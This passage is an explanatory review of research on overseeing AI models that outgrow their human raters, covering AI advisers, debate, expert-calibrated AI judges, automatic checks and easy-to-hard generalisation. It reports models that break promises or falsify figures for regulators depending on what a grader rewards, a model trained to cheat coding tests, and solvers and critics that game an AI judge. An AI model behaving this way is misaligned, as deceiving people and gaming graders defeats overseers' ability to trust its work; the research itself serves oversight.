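The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents. Most of the difference came from the documents describing a grader who rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise. This suggests that the model's honesty depended on the grader. In a second test, the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators. The difference was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

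The researchers also applied the method to a different model before and after training that rewarded cheating on coding tests. When the model chose between two ways of writing a list, the grader's stated preference shifted its code by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the model had apparently learned a broader tendency than a single trick.

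The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Models also didn't always apply what they had read in the documents, so a small difference can mean either that the grader has little influence or that the method failed. The graders described in the documents were automatic scoring programs, not people or reward models trained on people's votes.

If the finding extends to reward models, rater error becomes harder to limit. A model that has only picked up raters' preference for confident answers will show it on questions similar to those they voted on, but one that has learned to predict what raters approve could apply their mistakes to new subjects. It could also give correct answers only where it predicts raters will recognise them. Testing with the same kind of rater wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model has learned to produce answers they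 approve.

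## Help for raters and substitutes for them

When raters can't judge a model's answers well, developers can help the raters or take the reward from another source, such as a machine judge or an automatic check. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, some of them on people.

### Help from a model that is usually right

A language model is the most obvious helper, since it may know more than the rater. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with an OpenAI model. Participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

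People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after chatting with the model. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Participants ended up right 71% of the time overall, but in only 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's original answer was wrong, which implies about 82% in the other cases. If the model had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been 60%, five points higher than without help. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people pieced the answer together from what the model told them or noticed it contradicting itself, which a more consistent model would do less often.

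A second experiment gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list by GPT-4 of points worth checking. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%.

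The ten people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points for the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer without the list, though ten people are too few for a close comparison. Two of the ten beat everyone in the main experiment, and two did little better than guessing. The freelancers' scores would be expected to vary less if most of them usually followed GPT-4.

Online research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer in the later part of the experiment didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who checks a few of them may take this as support for the conclusion.

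### When overruling the model pays

Suppose a model is right on a share m of two-option questions, and a person rejects a share R of its wrong answers and a share F of its right ones. Then

accuracy = m(1 − F) + (1 − m)R

The person beats the model only if R/F exceeds m/(1 − m). If the model is right 75% of the time, the person must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In the chat experiment, people rejected 38% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, a ratio of about two. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. A rater who wants a high score should therefore defer more to a more accurate model.

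A rater who always defers has a false acceptance rate of 100%. With the 95% model, this rater is 95% accurate, yet the votes contain no information about which 5% of answers are wrong. A developer who wants to know whether help works should therefore measure R and F separately.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because they chatted longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people with the model did better simply because they answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. This strategy can beat the model alone only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

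### Two models on opposite sides

Raters find it harder to defer to a model when two models disagree. In a debate, each model argues for a different answer and a person picks the winner. The method relies on the hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science fiction stories the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters could read the stories, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help. In further tests with language models as judges, more persuasive arguments raised accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser.

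The debates helped partly because they quoted passages the judges didn't have. A non-expert reading a proof already has the whole text but can't follow it, so quotations would help much less.

In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, judged claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). People ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood, close to the 82% and 38% in the chat experiment. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept it only 49% of the time.

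*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known technologies using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of ten points and could be little better than guessing. The starting score of 41.3% may also have been low by chance, which would exaggerate the gain. Two other groups judged the same claim before and after a debate, and accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence of a real but modest benefit.

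| Study | No help | One adviser | Arguments for both answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat experiment | 55% | 69% | 73% |

In the last row, some participants read an argument for each answer before chatting with the model. The overall four-point difference could be due to chance, but these participants did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong.

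The adviser in the other three studies was wrong about half the time, which makes it a weak baseline, because a real developer would ask the model for its honest answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method like the ones these studies tested than with a leading model's honest answer.

Raters' confidence can help a developer choose which votes to keep. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right in 75% of the judgments they made with at least 85% confidence, but only 28% of their judgments were that confident. Filtering this way would be risky where people have researched a wrong answer and become more confident in it.

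### Debate as a training reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker model as the judge because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. One copy of a Gemini model solved a mathematics problem and another criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether to accept the answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

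Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A solver trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic's two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

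The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, but such limits also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps, using five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs can't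 establish a rule, but the failure resembles what happened to people who deferred to an adviser. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a single critique, like those CriticGPT writes, may be enough.

AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance.

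### Expert standards applied by a machine

An AI judge can also follow rules based on experts' reasoning. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, builds such a judge. Its staff interview experts about real answers, turn their reasoning into written standards, and have other experts label examples. They then adjust the AI judge until its verdicts match the labels.

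The company tested this on the sources that models cite when answering questions about the news. Two experts who hadn't written the standards agreed well on each source's type (Krippendorff's alpha 0.83). The finished judge agreed with the experts' verdicts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79. Two judges that AI coding agents built without expert standards or labels reached kappas of 0.03 and 0.30.

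The three judges were built separately, so the figures don't measure how much calibration improved any one of them. The other two weren't given the experts' definition of a bad source, which included commercial and state-controlled ones, so differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Forum AI was also testing its own method. On the sourcing of whole answers, the expert-guided judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the others.

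Written standards work best where experts already know what to look for. For example, someone can look up whether a government controls a news outlet. By contrast, AI researchers comparing research ideas were right about half the time and seemed to overrate complex mathematics. A judge calibrated to their verdicts would also overrate it in every idea it scored.

### Rewards from automatic checks

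On verifiable tasks, a developer doesn't need a judge. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key or, for code, runs tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed.

Automated checks avoid the fatigue and deference that can affect raters, but they repeat their mistakes. If a test suite accepts a faulty program, it will accept every program with that fault, and training will reinforce the fault just as it reinforces an error that raters share. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed their projects' tests. Checks of final answers also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

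Checks cover only the qualities that someone has written into them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this by training copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems with an answer checker. Another was trained on chat prompts with a reward model that had been trained on preference data, without an answer key. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in the table, are conversation tests scored by the share of comparisons a model wins.

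| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation a great deal, but far less than training on chat did. More checkable questions wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. The reward model was based on votes that contained errors, but it still provided useful feedback that the checker couldn't.

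A language model judged the conversations, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences. The gap on Arena-Hard persisted after adjusting for length and formatting (62.8% against 77.0%). More surprisingly, chat practice improved mathematics performance about as much as the checker did. That may not hold for stronger models on harder problems, and the checker was already slightly ahead on the hardest competition problems in the study.

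### From easy tasks to hard ones

Another approach is to train a model only on tasks that people judge well and hope that it behaves as well on the rest. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation, and the evidence for it is mixed.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) got encouraging results by taking problems that were too hard for a model to learn from directly and rewriting them in easier formats. After training on versions with four options, the model solved 11.1% of the original problems, which offered no options. After training on fill-in-the-blank versions, it solved 18.9%. But someone had to know the right answers to write the options, which isn't possible for a question nobody can answer.

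Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six test sets into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

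Image generation shows the same decline. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), a model practised drawing simple scenes that a program could check. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on the simplest of three levels, 8 on the next and 1 on the most complex. It had learned to meet single requirements fairly reliably, such as the number of objects, but not to meet many in one picture. Changing a task's form can hinder a model even more than making the task harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that practice on small problems helped with larger ones of the same form, but when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the practice barely helped or even did harm.

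These results don't quite measure what a developer short of good raters needs to know, which is how well good behaviour carries over to questions that no rater can judge. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are mostly not the ones that are hard for models. A question that no rater can judge may therefore be easy for the model, and good behaviour might then carry over to it better than these results suggest. Earlier work they cite also found that reward models trained on easy tasks can generalise to harder ones even when the models that write the answers don't.

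Some methods use no human labels at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model choose the labels that fit together best across a set of examples. This can help where people are poor judges. For example, models are far better than people at guessing a blogger's gender from their writing, and human labels failed to bring out the models' full ability. The method did no better than guessing when the task was to predict the researchers' arbitrary preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the poems could reveal that preference. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that methods of this kind can also pick out some other conspicuous feature instead of truth. Without reference labels, a developer might never notice this error.

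### Judging the parts instead of the whole

If raters can't judge a long piece of work, they might still be able to judge its parts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this idea in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* for a demanding case, in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable AI is safe. They assume that the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

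One argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely test a dangerous model by releasing it. The agents must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and someone must decide how much that evidence proves. People make shared mistakes about such questions, so training agents on human approval would remove only the errors that reviewers notice. Training on easier tasks might avoid this, but people would still have to judge the hard task to confirm that it had worked. The remaining option is to break the task into parts, which helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole.

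A simple calculation shows how much better they may have to be. Suppose every argument has ten steps, half of the arguments are sound, and the rest have one false step each. The rater judges each step independently and accepts the argument only if every step seems right.

| Accuracy on each step | Sound arguments accepted | Faulty arguments accepted | Accuracy on whole arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
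| 75% | 6% | 2% | 52% |
| 95% | 60% | 3% | 78% |
| 99% | 90% | 1% | 95% |

A rater who judges whole arguments correctly about 60% of the time would do worse by checking ten steps with 75% accuracy on each. Accepting arguments with a few doubtful steps would help, but even the best rule of this kind would keep accuracy below 58%. Debate could reduce the rater's work because a critic can point to a single step, which is then the only one the rater has to judge. But the critic must pick the right step, and that step may be a matter of judgment, such as whether an experiment on a small model is good evidence about a large one.

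Someone also has to combine the verdicts on the parts. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if the studies share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong whenever it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to handle linked errors like these, and that AI agents trained on the same data will produce more of them.

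They offer an argument and some examples but leave open how often the parts of real research are easier to judge. The argument is also weaker in fields where later experiments easily reveal mistakes. They suggest testing methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, using the experts' verdicts as reference labels.

### Will weak raters slow progress?

A common prediction is that progress will slow once models outgrow their raters, because votes will no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. Another is that automatic checks and AI judges will keep capability growing, while quality lags in work that nobody can check. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a pattern that matches the second prediction. Training with automatic checks has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and code, whereas models trained to write without a reliable checker tend to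 produce fluent but poor text.

Results in mathematics from 2026 are strong evidence against the first prediction. In 2025, models were still much better at ordinary proofs than at formal ones. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. The proof was far too long for any rater to judge by reading. It shows that a model can produce work far beyond what raters can assess and that people can still verify that the work is correct, though it doesn't show how much of Claude's ability came from training on checks.

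Professional work fits the second prediction, though less closely. In the same month, six leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on every task it gave them. But AI is also improving at such work. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, which would be difficult to explain if weak raters were a hard limit.

It's less clear that a lack of checks causes the lag. Office work depends on context and house style, which a model may not know. Epoch's graders could also see what was wrong with the work, including a badly set output limit that spoiled one model's experiment, so their judgment was good enough to give useful feedback. The obstacle may be the time this feedback takes, since a careful comparison of professional work can take more than an hour.

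A better test of whether checks drive progress would compare checkable and uncheckable parts of the same job. For example, a program can verify the formulas in a financial analyst's spreadsheet but not the advice in the accompanying memo. If checks drive progress, models should improve faster at the formulas than at the advice. If they improve at the same pace on both, general ability probably matters more than the source of the reward.

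The second prediction fits the evidence so far better, though some of the progress spreads to uncheckable work. Gains will probably be fastest where a program can check the result, and slower where experts can recognise good work but charge a lot to do it. Where experts are close to chance, as in choosing research ideas, their ratings can't show whether models are improving. Someone would have to carry out the ideas and see which work.
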